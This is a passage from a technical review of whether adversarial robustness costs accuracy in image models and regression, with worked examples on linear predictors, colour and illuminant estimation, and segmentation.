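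The results on CIFAR-10 include the original ordinary network as a baseline. Robust accuracy is again measured by AutoAttack at 8/255.

| ViT-B version | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.26% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training of all weights | 85.04% | 41.16% |
| SAFT | 82.55% | 41.61% |
| TRADES on all weights | 86.24% | 41.38% |
| SAFT with TRADES | 87.00% | 41.04% |

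With standard adversarial training, SAFT gained less than half a point of robust accuracy and lost another 2.5 points of standard accuracy. With TRADES, it gained 0.8 points of standard accuracy and lost 0.3 points of robust accuracy. In both cases, SAFT mostly exchanged one kind of accuracy for the other, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not eliminate the trade-off. Its clearest benefit is that it uses 5.6 gigabytes of memory instead of 6.6, though it does not shorten training. Even the most accurate robust version in the table has 9.3 points less standard accuracy than the ordinary network it started from.

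## When does regression have the same trade-off?

Regression can have the same trade-off in principle, depending on the noise in the labels, the perturbation limit and how much each input varies. If the true function is linear, the labels are exact and the perturbation limit is small enough, the most accurate predictor is also the most robust linear one. Theorems on nonlinear regression do not show whether deep networks for images must lose accuracy to become robust.

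### Error without a class boundary

In regression, the squared error grows gradually as a perturbation moves the prediction away from the true value, because there is no class boundary to cross. Suppose a network correctly estimates that a wall is 10 metres away. A perturbation that moves the estimate to 10.2 metres raises the squared error from 0 to 0.04. If the task were only to classify the wall as nearer or farther than 15 metres, the output would still be correct.

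In *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) point out that for some input distributions, including the normal distribution, every classifier's error under ℓ2 attack approaches 100% as the number of inputs grows. This does not happen in their regression task, because the loss varies smoothly.

### The adversarial risk of a linear predictor

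A linear predictor multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, which gives w·x. Its error on an unaltered example is y − w·x, and a perturbation δ changes this to y − w·x − w·δ. The most that a perturbation of size 1 can raise the prediction is the dual norm of the weights:

‖w‖* = max w·δ, where the maximum runs over ‖δ‖ ≤ 1

With a limit of ε, the adversary can move the prediction by ε‖w‖* in either direction, and the worst choice is the direction that enlarges the existing error. Therefore

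adversarial risk = E[ (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖*)² ]

For an ℓ2 limit, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of the weights. For an ℓ∞ limit, it is the sum of their absolute values, as in the support vector machine of Tsipras and colleagues. The choice of limit matters most when a predictor uses many inputs. If 3,072 equal weights have a Euclidean length of 1, their absolute values add up to about 55, so an ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 0.03 can move the prediction by 1.7. A single weight of 1 has the same Euclidean length, but the adversary can then move the prediction by only 0.03.

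If the inputs and the label noise are normally distributed with mean zero, so is the error, and its variance is the standard risk S. The average size of such an error is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation √S. Expanding the square gives

adversarial risk = S + 2√(2/π) · ε‖w‖* · √S + ε²‖w‖*²

Javanmard and colleagues derive this formula for ℓ2 limits, and *Precise Accuracy / Robustness Tradeoffs in Regression* (Dohmatob and Scetbon, 2024) uses it for every norm. S is smallest at the true weights and ‖w‖* is smallest when the weights are zero, so the most robust predictor lies between the two.

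### A worked example

Suppose the inputs are independent with variance 1, the true weights have a Euclidean length of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the adversary has an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Among all weights of a given length, those pointing in the same direction as the true ones have the lowest standard risk. The search therefore reduces to a single number a, which scales the true weights. The standard risk is

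S = (1 − a)² + 0.1²

With the true weights, a = 1 and S = 0.01. The adversarial risk is

0.01 + 2 × 0.798 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.01 + 0.0798 + 0.25 = 0.340

With a = 0.93, the standard risk is 0.0049 + 0.01 = 0.0149, and its square root is 0.122. The adversarial risk is

0.0149 + 2 × 0.798 × 0.5 × 0.93 × 0.122 + 0.25 × 0.93² = 0.0149 + 0.0906 + 0.2162 = 0.322

| Scale a | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
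|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.3398 |
| 0.98 | 0.0104 | 0.3302 |
| 0.95 | 0.0125 | 0.3229 |
| 0.93 | 0.0149 | 0.3217 |
| 0.90 | 0.0200 | 0.3241 |
| 0.80 | 0.0500 | 0.3527 |

Shrinking the weights by 7% lowers the adversarial risk by 5% but raises the standard risk by 49%. Shrinking them further raises both risks, so only scaling factors between about 0.93 and 1 involve a trade-off.

The conflict also applies to nonlinear predictors. The true weights give the average label for each input, so no predictor of any kind has a lower standard risk. Since a different predictor has a lower adversarial risk, no single predictor can minimize both risks.

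### Exact labels and an adversary who does not know the noise

Without noise, the true weights have zero standard risk. Shrinking them by a small fraction h creates an average error of 0.80h before any attack and reduces the adversary's shift by only εh. Shrinking therefore lowers adversarial risk only if ε exceeds √(2/π), or about 0.80. Below that threshold, the true weights minimize both risks among linear predictors, so there is no trade-off among them.

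Above the limit, the best scale falls quickly. At ε = 1 it is exactly one half, which lowers the adversarial risk from 1 to 0.90 and raises the standard risk from 0 to 0.25. Once ε reaches √(π/2), or about 1.25, the best linear predictor always predicts zero.

Noise removes this threshold because even the true weights now make errors. Shrinking the weights by a small fraction h adds only about h² to the standard risk, but it reduces the adversary's shift in proportion to h. Some shrinking therefore helps at every positive ε, although the effect is tiny when there is little noise. With a noise standard deviation of 0.01 and ε = 0.5, the best scale is about 0.992.

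This argument assumes an adversary who knows the noisy label and can push the prediction away from it. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, instead measure the error against the true function, arguing that an adversary would not normally know a future label. With this measure, the noise in the worked example adds the same 0.01 to every predictor's adversarial risk, so the best weights are the same as they would be with exact labels. At ε = 0.5, the true weights have an adversarial risk of 0.260, and scaling them by 0.93 raises it to 0.283. The trade-off in the table therefore arises only because the adversary can exploit the noise.

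### Inputs that vary little

A trade-off can also arise at small perturbation limits with exact labels, if the prediction depends on inputs that hardly vary. Suppose one input has a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 1, while another has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a weight of 10. Both contribute equally to the output's variance of 2, but the same change to the second input moves the output ten times as far. Shrinking the weights can now reduce adversarial risk once ε exceeds about 0.08 instead of 0.80. At ε = 0.2, the true weights have an adversarial risk of 4.04. The best linear weights, about 0.87 and 0.61, lower it to 1.27 but raise the standard risk from 0 to 0.90.

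The low-variance input plays the same part here as non-robust features do in classification, or the low-noise features in Kumano's theorem.

Dohmatob and Scetbon give a general recipe for near-optimal robustness. For independent inputs and an ℓ2 limit, it multiplies the true weight of each input by

λᵢ / (λᵢ + ε²)

where λᵢ is the variance of that input. They prove that the resulting predictor's adversarial risk is within a constant factor of the lowest possible for a linear predictor. For normally distributed data, the risk formula implies a factor of at most 1.8.

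They then define a "free lunch" threshold as the standard risk of the predictor from this recipe. Accepting that much standard risk is enough to get near-optimal robustness. The name is slightly misleading, because reaching the threshold may require giving up accuracy.

In the worked example with noise, the recipe scales the weights by 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. In the table, these scaled weights do worse than the true weights on both measures. We can't use a result that holds only up to a constant factor to detect a 5% gain in robustness, but we can use it to identify tasks where an accurate predictor is many times less robust than it could be.

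To find such tasks, Dohmatob and Scetbon order the input directions by variance and assume that the variance of direction k falls as a power of k and its squared true weight falls as k⁻ᶜ. If c is above 1, the sum of the squared weights stays bounded as directions are added, and the true weights are close to optimally robust. If c is 1 or less, the sum grows without bound. A small perturbation can then greatly change the output of a very accurate predictor, and a predictor that largely ignores the low-variance directions is much more robust.

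They also consider ℓ∞ attacks on inputs of equal variance, with true weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With 3,072 inputs, exact labels and ε = 0.1, the true weights have an adversarial risk of 0.74. Keeping only the ten largest weights lowers this to 0.32 but raises the standard risk from zero to 0.095, about 6% of the output's variance. The thousands of small weights add little to the prediction, but together they account for most of the change an adversary can make to it.

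### The effect of sample size

Javanmard and colleagues calculated the best possible trade-off curve for linear predictors with independent inputs of equal variance. Every point on the curve comes from scaling the true weights w₀ down to w₀/(1 + γ), where γ depends on the noise, the perturbation limit ε and the importance given to standard risk. In their main illustration, the noise is as strong as the signal and ε = 0.5. The most robust weights are about half as large as the true ones. Compared with the true weights, they lower the adversarial risk from 2.05 to 1.76 and raise the standard risk from 1 to 1.23, in units of the noise variance.

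They also derived the exact risks after adversarial training on a finite sample, in the limit where the numbers of examples and weights grow in a fixed ratio. With fewer examples than weights, adversarial training with small to moderate ε lowers the standard risk because it shrinks the weights, which reduces overfitting much as a penalty on large weights does. With ten times as many examples as weights, this benefit almost disappears and the standard risk soon rises with ε. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar reversal on MNIST.

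As n/p grows without limit, adversarial training reaches every point on the best possible curve. More data therefore brings the predictor closer to the curve but does not remove the trade-off. In Raghunathan and colleagues' regression example, by contrast, enough data does remove the loss.

The standard risk also depends on the number of weights. With ordinary training, it peaks when there are about as many weights as examples, then falls again as more weights are added. Javanmard and colleagues found the same pattern, known as double descent, under adversarial training, but a larger ε moved the peak towards more weights per example.

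### When every accurate predictor is sharp

Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, gives a bound that requires neither a linear predictor nor normally distributed inputs. It depends on how far a permitted perturbation can move the prediction:

L(f) = E[ max |f(x + δ) − f(x)|² ], where the maximum runs over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

If the loss is half the squared error, every predictor f satisfies

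standard risk + adversarial risk ≥ L(f)/6

Two predictions that are far apart cannot both be close to the same label. If an adversary can move an estimate by 2 metres, either the original estimate or the altered one is wrong by at least 1 metre.

Suppose that every predictor with nearly the lowest standard risk is "sharp", meaning that L(f) is much larger than this risk. Then none of them can have a low adversarial risk, so any predictor that does must be less accurate. This holds for both linear predictors and deep networks, and Bahmani proves similar bounds for classification.

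The bound does not guarantee that a less accurate predictor would be more robust. In the example with exact labels and ε = 0.5, the true weights have a standard risk of zero and L(f) = 0.25, so they are sharp in this sense. Accuracy and low adversarial risk are incompatible in this example, but no other linear predictor has a lower adversarial risk than the true weights.

Bahmani applies the bound to polynomial ridge functions, which have the form (w·x)ᵖ. Despite the name, they have nothing to do with ridge regression: each depends on the inputs only through the single number w·x. Robustness and accuracy become incompatible, unless the noise is strong compared with the signal, when ε is much larger than the smaller of

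(Cᵖ/p) · √(λ*/SNR) and C · √(λ*/SNR^(1/p))

SNR is the average squared output of the true function divided by the noise variance. C is a constant that limits how often w·x takes extreme values, and λ* is the largest possible ratio of the variance of w·x to ‖w‖*². For linear regression with an ℓ2 limit and independent inputs of variance 1, the threshold is the noise standard deviation divided by the length of the true weights, which is 0.1 in the worked example. The adversarial risk of the true weights is 3.6 times their standard risk at ε = 0.1 and 34 times at ε = 0.5.

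For ℓ∞ attacks on d such inputs, Bahmani puts λ* at 1/d, so the threshold shrinks as 1/√d. But 1/d is the smallest value of the ratio, which occurs when the weights are all equal in size. The largest value is 1, which occurs when the predictor uses a single input. The warning about high dimensions therefore applies only to linear predictors that spread their weight over many inputs.

The paper is also inconsistent about how the polynomial's degree affects robustness. Its introduction suggests that higher degrees reduce it, but a later calculation gives a stricter threshold for lower degrees. For normally distributed inputs, a direct calculation supports the introduction. When w·x has variance 1 and an adversary can change it by up to 0.1, L(f) is 1.0% of the average squared output for a linear function, 1.4% for a square and 2.0% for a cube.

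### Nonlinear regression with limited data

Peng and Yang studied how well any method can learn an unknown smooth function from n noisy examples. For functions with a bounded slope, the lowest achievable adversarial risk in the worst case is, up to constant factors,

ε² + n^(−2β/(2β+d))

Here d is the number of input variables and β ≥ 1 measures smoothness. The second term is the standard risk, which falls as the amount of data grows. The first term is the error added by the attack. More data cannot reduce it, because the true function itself can change by an amount proportional to ε within the permitted range.

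The attack makes little difference until ε reaches about n^(−β/(2β+d)). With a million examples (n) and β = 2, this threshold is 0.01 for two inputs (d = 2) and 0.32 for twenty, ignoring constants. The threshold is higher with more inputs because the function is harder to learn, so a small attack adds relatively little to an already large error. Even an exact copy of the true function would have the ε² term in its error, so the formula does not show that an accurate method must be less robust than an inaccurate one.

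A conflict does appear if the predictor must fit its noisy training labels exactly, as large networks often do. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) proved that such predictors can achieve the best convergence rate for standard risk but not for adversarial risk. A predictor can follow the true function almost everywhere, with a narrow spike at each training point to match its noisy label. The spikes hardly affect the average error on new examples, but an adversary can move an input onto the worst spike within reach.

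When a method fits every noisy label, more data raises its adversarial risk by adding spikes. In one simulation with a single input and ε = 0.1, the adversarial risk of such a method rose from 1.23 to 2.25 as the training set grew from 80 to 300 examples, while the risk of a method that smoothed out the noise fell from 0.19 to 0.12. Dohmatob (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, reached the related conclusion that memorising even a fraction of noisy labels forces the output of simplified two-layer networks to change steeply with the input.

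Peng and Yang also trained an ordinary neural network to predict cars' fuel economy from their weight and horsepower, using 300 cars for training and 92 for testing. Between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the training data, the median standard error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. With perturbations limited to an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 on inputs scaled from 0 to 1, the median adversarial error more than doubled, from 1.31 to 3.04. The adversarial error was lowest after 20 passes and the standard error after 30. Stopping when the network was most robust would thus make it slightly less accurate, but training long past both points raised the errors much more.

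*On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (Dohmatob and Bietti, 2022) found an exact trade-off between accuracy and robustness, even with unlimited data and no noise. The true function is quadratic, and the network has too few units to represent all of it. The network learns the strongest parts of the function first during training. If it captures 70% of the function by the paper's measure, its relative test error is 30% and its average squared gradient is 70% of the true function's. Adding units lowers the error and raises the squared gradient by the same number of percentage points.

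But a small gradient means only that the output is stable, and a predictor that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly stable. Adversarial risk also includes the error present before the attack. For sufficiently small ε, the larger network therefore has both lower standard risk and lower adversarial risk, so this exchange is not a trade-off between the two risks.

The formula for linear predictors also extends to kernel regression, which fits a nonlinear function by applying a linear predictor to a large set of features computed from the input. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the adversary perturb these features directly. The worst squared error is then

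(|y − f(x)| + ε‖f‖)²

where ‖f‖ is the length of the weights on the features. This is an upper bound on the damage from a corresponding set of input changes, because an adversary who can alter only the input cannot produce every change in the features. When they let the training limit shrink as data grew, the method predicted unaltered data about as well as kernel ridge regression with a carefully tuned penalty. Adversarial training can thus work as ordinary regularisation when the aim is accuracy and not resistance to a fixed attack.

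### What carries over to deep networks on images

For a small enough perturbation of an image x, a deep network f behaves almost like a linear predictor with weights ∇f(x). Its worst error under perturbations of size up to ε is then approximately |y − f(x)| + ε‖∇f(x)‖*. Reducing the gradient makes the network more robust, but it may also prevent the network from following real changes in the quantity it estimates.

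The linear theorems do not show how large this conflict is for images. Shrinking a linear predictor's weights reduces its response everywhere, but a deep network can be less sensitive around some images than others. Normally distributed inputs fill the whole space, while photographs leave large gaps where a network could change its answer without harming standard accuracy. Bahmani warns against generalising from simple models of this kind, most of which have a simple, nearly optimal predictor.

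Dohmatob and Scetbon offer a rough prediction for two image collections, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. They treat the class label as a number and predict it by kernel regression, a stand-in for very wide networks. They estimate the exponent c from published measurements as 0.04 for MNIST and 0.16 for Fashion-MNIST. Both are well below 1, which implies an unavoidable trade-off. However, the calculation assumes normally distributed features and an adversary who can change those features directly, and they did not test the prediction by attacking an image model.

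The theorem about fitting noisy labels is also hard to apply to images. It implies lasting damage only if ε is at least about n^(−1/d), which is large enough for the adversary to usually reach a training point. With n = 50,000 images and d = 3,072 pixel values, this threshold is 0.996 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if images varied in only 15 independent directions, the threshold would be about 0.49, far above the usual ε of 8/255. A network that fits noisy labels may still be fragile at small ε, but this theorem would not explain why.

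Bahmani's bound avoids these assumptions, but using it to prove a trade-off would require showing that every nearly optimal predictor is sharp, not just the networks researchers have trained. The true values set a firmer limit. If a permitted change can turn a photograph of a wall 10 metres away into one of a wall 11 metres away, permitted changes to either photograph can also produce some image halfway between them. Any estimate for that image is wrong by at least half a metre for one of the two walls. This ambiguity raises the lowest adversarial risk any predictor can achieve, but it creates a trade-off only if a less accurate predictor handles it better.

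## Does the trade-off appear in colour estimation?

Estimating the average colour of an image involves almost no trade-off, because computing the average exactly gives the right answer and a small perturbation barely changes it. The colour of the light in a scene is harder to estimate, since the pixels do not fully determine it. Existing experiments do not show whether robust training would make such estimates less accurate.

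### The average colour of an image

The argument about average colour is a derivation, not an experiment. If an image has n pixels with red values x₁ to xₙ, its average red value is

m = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

and the green and blue averages work the same way. An adversary with an ℓ∞ limit of ε changes each value by at most ε, so the average also changes by at most ε. With ε = 8/255, that is about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. An average red value of 102 out of 255 could end anywhere from 94 to 110.

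An ℓ2 adversary can move each average by at most ε/√n, where n is the number of pixels. The usual limit of ε = 0.5 allows a shift of 0.016, or about four of the 255 steps, in a 1,024-pixel CIFAR-10 picture, but only about half a step in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

The size of the error depends on what counts as the correct answer for the altered image. If the correct answer is the average of the altered pixels, computing the exact average gives zero standard risk and zero adversarial risk, so there is no trade-off at any perturbation limit.

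The usual formula for adversarial risk instead keeps the original image's average as the correct answer after the image is perturbed. A predictor that returns the perturbed image's exact average is then off by at most ε, so its squared error is at most ε², or about 0.001 at ε = 8/255. No other predictor can have an adversarial risk more than 0.001 lower, so any trade-off must be tiny.

No predictor can guarantee an error below ε on every image either. If two images differ by 2ε in every value, their averages are 2ε apart, but an adversary can turn both into the image halfway between them, as with the two photographs of a wall. The predictor then gives the same answer for both, and that answer is off by at least ε for one of them.

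Pulling the estimates towards the collection's overall average lowers the adversarial risk only if the adversary's limit ε is larger than the average distance between an image's own average and the overall one. If that distance is 0.1, ε must be above about 25/255. Linear regression with exact labels also has a threshold of this kind.

The score of Tsipras and colleagues' averaging classifier also moves by at most ε, but that shift can reverse its sign and produce the wrong label.

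### Why a trained network can still be fragile

A network trained to estimate an image's average colour, m, may learn a different rule that gives nearly the same answers on ordinary photographs. Let D be the average of the image's odd-numbered columns minus the average of its even-numbered columns. Neighbouring columns usually look alike, so D is usually close to zero, and a network that computed m + 5D would be almost as accurate as one that computed m exactly. If D were 0.001, for example, the error would be 0.005.

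An adversary could raise every value in the odd columns by ε and lower every value in the even columns by ε. This leaves m unchanged but adds 2ε to D, which moves the network's estimate by 10ε. At ε = 8/255, the error is about 0.31, ten times the largest error an adversary could cause if the network computed the exact average.

Removing the 5D term would make this network both more accurate and more robust. A successful attack on a colour-estimating network is therefore not evidence of a trade-off. If adversarial training made such a network less accurate at the usual limits, the training method would probably be the cause, because a single linear layer can compute the exact average.

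### Attacks on networks that estimate average colour

*What does an Adversarial Color look like?*, a 2022 NeurIPS workshop paper, attacked simple networks trained to estimate colour. It first had to define an adversarial example for this task, because the obvious criterion in classification, a wrong label, doesn't carry over to colour estimates, which are nearly always slightly off.

The experiments varied the architecture, the dataset, the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights during training) and the initial weights. They compared convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image, with fully connected networks, which have a separate weight for every pixel.

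Attacks on the fully connected networks were generally sparser, concentrating on fewer input values. Training with stochastic gradient descent, a common optimiser, made attacks less sparse for both architectures. The convolutional networks were more robust, and attacks on them were more alike across datasets.

The paper's explanation is that networks learn different features for different kinds of task. Recognising an object requires combining its parts, while average colour is a property of the whole image. This alone does not explain why convolutional networks, which suit object recognition, were also more robust when estimating average colour.

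The derivation above suggests a possible reason. The exact average gives every pixel the same weight, so the most effective ℓ∞ attack on it changes every pixel equally. A sparse attack suggests that a network depends heavily on a few pixels and so has not learned the exact average. Convolutional networks treat most positions alike by design, so they may come closer to learning it.

None of the four factors was adversarial training. The paper shows that design choices affect how fragile a colour-estimating network is, but it does not measure how much accuracy a network loses when it is made more robust.

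### The same images, two tasks

If a network's fragility depends on the task as well as the images, networks trained on the same images for different tasks should differ in how fragile they are. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) tested this with two classification tasks in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*. They blended each CIFAR-10 image with an MNIST digit in equal parts, then trained some networks to name the digit and others to name the object.

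They trained three architectures 20 times each: LeNet (a small, early convolutional network), ResNet-50 and a fully connected network with one hidden layer. To compare networks with different standard accuracies, they measured accuracy f at limits from 0 to 0.3 and calculated

R = (average of f(ε) over the range) / f(0)

A network whose accuracy fell steadily from 80% to 40% would score 60/80 = 0.75, and one that lost no accuracy would score 1.

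For all three architectures, the networks that named digits were more robust than those that named objects, except after the first pass through the training data for LeNet and ResNet-50. The contrast between stroke and background may explain part of the difference. A white stroke still differs from its black background by about 0.5 in the blended image, while many details that distinguish a cat from a dog are much fainter.

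The images mattered too. Networks that named digits in the blended pictures were generally less robust than networks trained on plain MNIST.

Kunhardt and colleagues used only FGSM, a one-step attack, so a stronger attack might change the size of the gap. They deliberately left out adversarial training. Both of their tasks require choosing a class, so the experiment does not compare classification with regression. Still, the results make it plausible that a network estimating average colour would be more robust than one naming objects in the same photographs.

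### Average colour in robust classifiers

Average colour can also help a classifier recognise objects. Many pictures of ships contain a lot of blue, for example, and a small perturbation cannot change an image's average colour by much. Adversarial training should therefore preserve a classifier's use of average colour, even as it stops the classifier from using features that are easier to perturb.

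Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, tested this by replacing every pixel in each test image with the image's average colour, which removes all shape and texture. The table shows how often ResNet-18 networks still gave the right label, alongside the ℓ2 limit used in training.

| Dataset | Guessing | Ordinary | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
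| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 8.00% | 16.66% | 15.57% | 17.57% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 1.08% | 1.18% | 1.40% | 2.76% |

On ImageNet, where random guessing gives 0.1% accuracy, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.26% and one trained at ε = 5 scored 0.43%. These scores are low because it is hard to identify an object from its average colour. The ordinary networks may also do badly because plain coloured squares look nothing like their training images, so the test does not prove that they ignore colour.

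Relying on average colour can make a network more vulnerable to a coloured border. When Carletti and colleagues added one five pixels wide to ImageNet photographs, robust networks lost more than twice as much accuracy as ordinary ones. The border covers less than 9% of the picture, but a white one would raise an average brightness of 0.45 to about 0.50. This shift is larger than an ℓ∞ adversary can produce at ε = 8/255, because the border changes some pixels by far more than ε.

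### When colour becomes a category

Naming a colour is a classification task, so a small change near the boundary between two colours can alter the answer. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that finds a traffic sign in a photograph, labels each of the sign's pixels red, blue or yellow by hue, and takes a weighted vote. The program was meant to catch attacks on a separate sign classifier. If the classifier gives a red sign the label of a blue one, the two outputs conflict.

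The attack used PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of eight steps to make the classifier mistake stop signs for blue or yellow signs. On the images that fooled the classifier, the program still output "red" 93.5% of the time when the target was a blue sign and 95.3% of the time when it was a yellow one.

Those attacks did not target the colour program itself. When Eykholt and colleagues searched for changes of up to eight steps that would alter its answer, they found none for about 75% of the stop signs. The rest were mostly poor images, such as very dark ones.

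Dark images are a problem because hue depends on the ratios between the three colour values, and a small change can alter those ratios greatly when the values are low. Suppose a dark pixel has red, green and blue values of 20, 12 and 10. If an adversary lowers the red by eight and raises the blue by eight, the values become 12, 12 and 18, and the pixel turns blue. The same change to a bright red pixel of 200, 40 and 30 gives 192, 40 and 38, which is still clearly red.

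### Estimating the colour of the light

A white wall looks yellowish under a household lamp and bluish in the shade. People mostly discount the light and see the wall as white, an ability called colour constancy. To imitate it, a camera has to estimate the colour of the light, a task called illuminant estimation, and correct the image. The pixels alone do not determine the colour of the light, because a yellowish picture could show a white wall in yellow light or a yellow wall in white light.

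Only the ratios between the red, green and blue parts of the light matter. Researchers therefore treat the true and estimated colours as arrows in three dimensions and measure the angle between them. For example, white light (1, 1, 1) and slightly warmer light (1.1, 1, 0.9) are about 4.7 degrees apart.

One of the oldest methods, the grey-world rule, takes the average colour of the image as the colour of the light. An attack that changes each pixel value by at most ε can change the red, green and blue averages by at most ε each. If all three averages are 0.4, an adversary with ε = 8/255 can turn the estimate by up to 4.3 degrees by raising one average and lowering the other two. If they are all 0.1, the estimate can turn by up to 18 degrees, because the same shift changes the ratios between the colours more in a dark image. For comparison, good networks have average errors of one to three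 degrees on unaltered photographs.

Colour estimation is also more likely to involve a trade-off in principle. Even the best possible estimator makes errors, because the pixels are ambiguous, and an adversary who knows the true light can enlarge those errors. In linear regression, such errors created a trade-off at every perturbation limit above zero, though that result may not carry over to deep networks.

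### Training against changes in brightness

Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) applied adversarial training to illuminant estimation in *Boosting Illuminant Estimation in Deep Color Constancy through Enhancing Brightness Robustness*. They used changes in brightness instead of small changes to individual pixel values. Making a scene brighter or darker should not alter the estimated colour of its light.

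They first rendered 800 images from 20 scenes, five light colours and eight lamp positions. They trained six networks on images from four of the positions and tested them on the other four. The networks' average errors ranged from 0.12 to 0.79 degrees on the training images and from 0.81 to 2.96 degrees on the test images. Sensitivity to brightness probably explains part of this gap, but some of it may be ordinary overfitting, because the networks trained on the same 400 images thousands of times. Moving the lamp also changes the shadows and highlights, which may contribute to the gap.

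Their training method, BRE, works as follows:

1. Start with a curve that maps each pixel's old brightness to a new one, made of 32 adjustable segments.
2. Use the gradient to change the curve in the direction that increases the network's angular error.
3. Multiply the three colour values of each pixel by the same factor to give it the new brightness. This keeps their ratios the same.
4. Blend the result with the original image in a random proportion and train on the blend.

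For five of the six networks, an extra term in the loss penalises differences between the internal features of the original and altered images. The table gives average angular errors in degrees, before and after adding BRE. ColorChecker and Cube+ contain real photographs taken under light of known colour.

| Network | ColorChecker | Cube+ | Rendered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECF | 2.95 → 2.74 | 1.60 → 1.49 | 2.74 → 1.49 |
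| GC³ | 2.33 → 2.22 | 1.47 → 1.32 | 2.27 → 2.00 |
| Quasi-UCC | 2.24 → 2.11 | 1.69 → 1.63 | 2.96 → 2.63 |
| FC4 | 1.86 → 1.78 | 1.55 → 1.50 | 0.81 → 0.59 |
| EIL-Net | 1.63 → 1.60 | 1.34 → 1.30 | 0.99 → 0.60 |
| C4 | 1.58 → 1.52 | 1.40 → 1.31 | 1.16 → 0.71 |

Every network became more accurate on unaltered photographs and on the rendered images. Some gains on photographs are only a few hundredths of a degree, and all experiments used the same random seed, so the consistent improvement across networks is better evidence than any single figure. The GC³ result on rendered images is doubtful because another table in the paper lists that network's error without BRE as 2.00 degrees.

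Choosing the brightness changes adversarially seems to matter. When Xie and colleagues used random changes for C4 instead, its median error rose slightly, from 1.09 to 1.13 degrees on ColorChecker and from 0.97 to 0.99 on Cube+. The full method lowered the original medians to 1.05 and 0.89.

The improvement probably has the same cause as in CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on rotated and shifted pictures, since ordinary photographs already vary in brightness too. The attack also preserves the ratios between colours within each pixel, so it cannot exploit the weakness of dark images.

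The study is therefore an example of adversarial training without a loss of accuracy, but for a mild perturbation. It does not report errors under a worst-case attack at test time, since the position of the lamp determined the brightness of the rendered test images. Xie and colleagues say they aimed to handle natural variation, not to resist malicious attacks. They describe the work as the first to use adversarial attacks and defences to improve colour constancy. In *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, Afifi and Brown (2019) had earlier studied the reverse problem of how colour-constancy errors affect the performance of deep networks.

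### The missing comparison

A direct test would be to train one architecture on one set of images for three tasks: naming the main object, estimating the average colour and estimating the colour of the light. Rendered scenes would suit this because the correct answers are known. For each task, researchers would train an ordinary version and adversarial versions at several ℓ∞ limits, repeat the training with different random seeds, and measure the errors with and without a strong attack, such as PGD with many steps and restarts.

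The average-colour task would be a control. Computing the exact average gives zero error on unattacked images and shows how small the error under attack can be. If adversarial training at 8/255 made the average-colour networks less accurate, the training method could also cause some of the loss in object recognition. If only the object and light networks lost accuracy, the cause would more likely be what those tasks require. Because the errors have different units, the fairest comparison would express each loss as a share of the error from a constant answer.

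## Does the trade-off appear in depth, motion, segmentation, driving and image reconstruction?

Robust training clearly lowers performance on unattacked images in object detection and usually does so in gesture recognition, while the best segmentation networks lose little. The evidence is more limited for tasks that estimate a quantity, such as depth. Robust depth networks lose almost no accuracy when the attack is confined to one object in the scene. Studies of optical flow attacked only ordinary networks, so they can show that these networks are fragile but not whether making them robust would lower their accuracy. A large study of steering counted crashes only when there was no attack.

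### Segmentation

Semantic segmentation classifies every pixel in an image. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels classified correctly. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is a stricter score. For each class, it divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by the total area they cover together, then averages the results over all classes. If a network marks 100 pixels as "dog", the dog covers 100 pixels, and 80 pixels are in both regions, the score for dogs is 80/120, or 67%.

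In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) trained networks on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 object classes and a background class. The networks used the UPerNet design with a ConvNeXt-T backbone, which extracts features from the image. Each table cell gives pixel accuracy, then mIoU.

| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ attack at 4/255 |
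|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.4% / 77.2% | at most 4.9% / 0.6% |
| Adversarial, two attack steps, 50 epochs | 93.4% / 77.4% | 2.6% / 0.1% |
| Adversarial, five attack steps, 50 epochs | 91.9% / 73.1% | 86.7% / 59.0% |
| Adversarial, five attack steps, 300 epochs | 92.8% / 75.5% | 88.6% / 64.8% |
| Adversarial, five attack steps, 50 epochs, robust backbone | 92.7% / 75.2% | 88.6% / 64.9% |

The network in the last row, whose backbone came from an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, lost 0.7 points of pixel accuracy and 2.0 points of mIoU (1.3 by another table in the paper). At the same limit, matched ImageNet classifiers lost 5.8 to 9.8 points. Pixel accuracy probably understates the loss, because background fills much of a typical VOC picture and is relatively easy to label. Part of the remaining loss also depends on training length, since six times as many epochs recovered 2.4 points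 of mIoU without a robust backbone.

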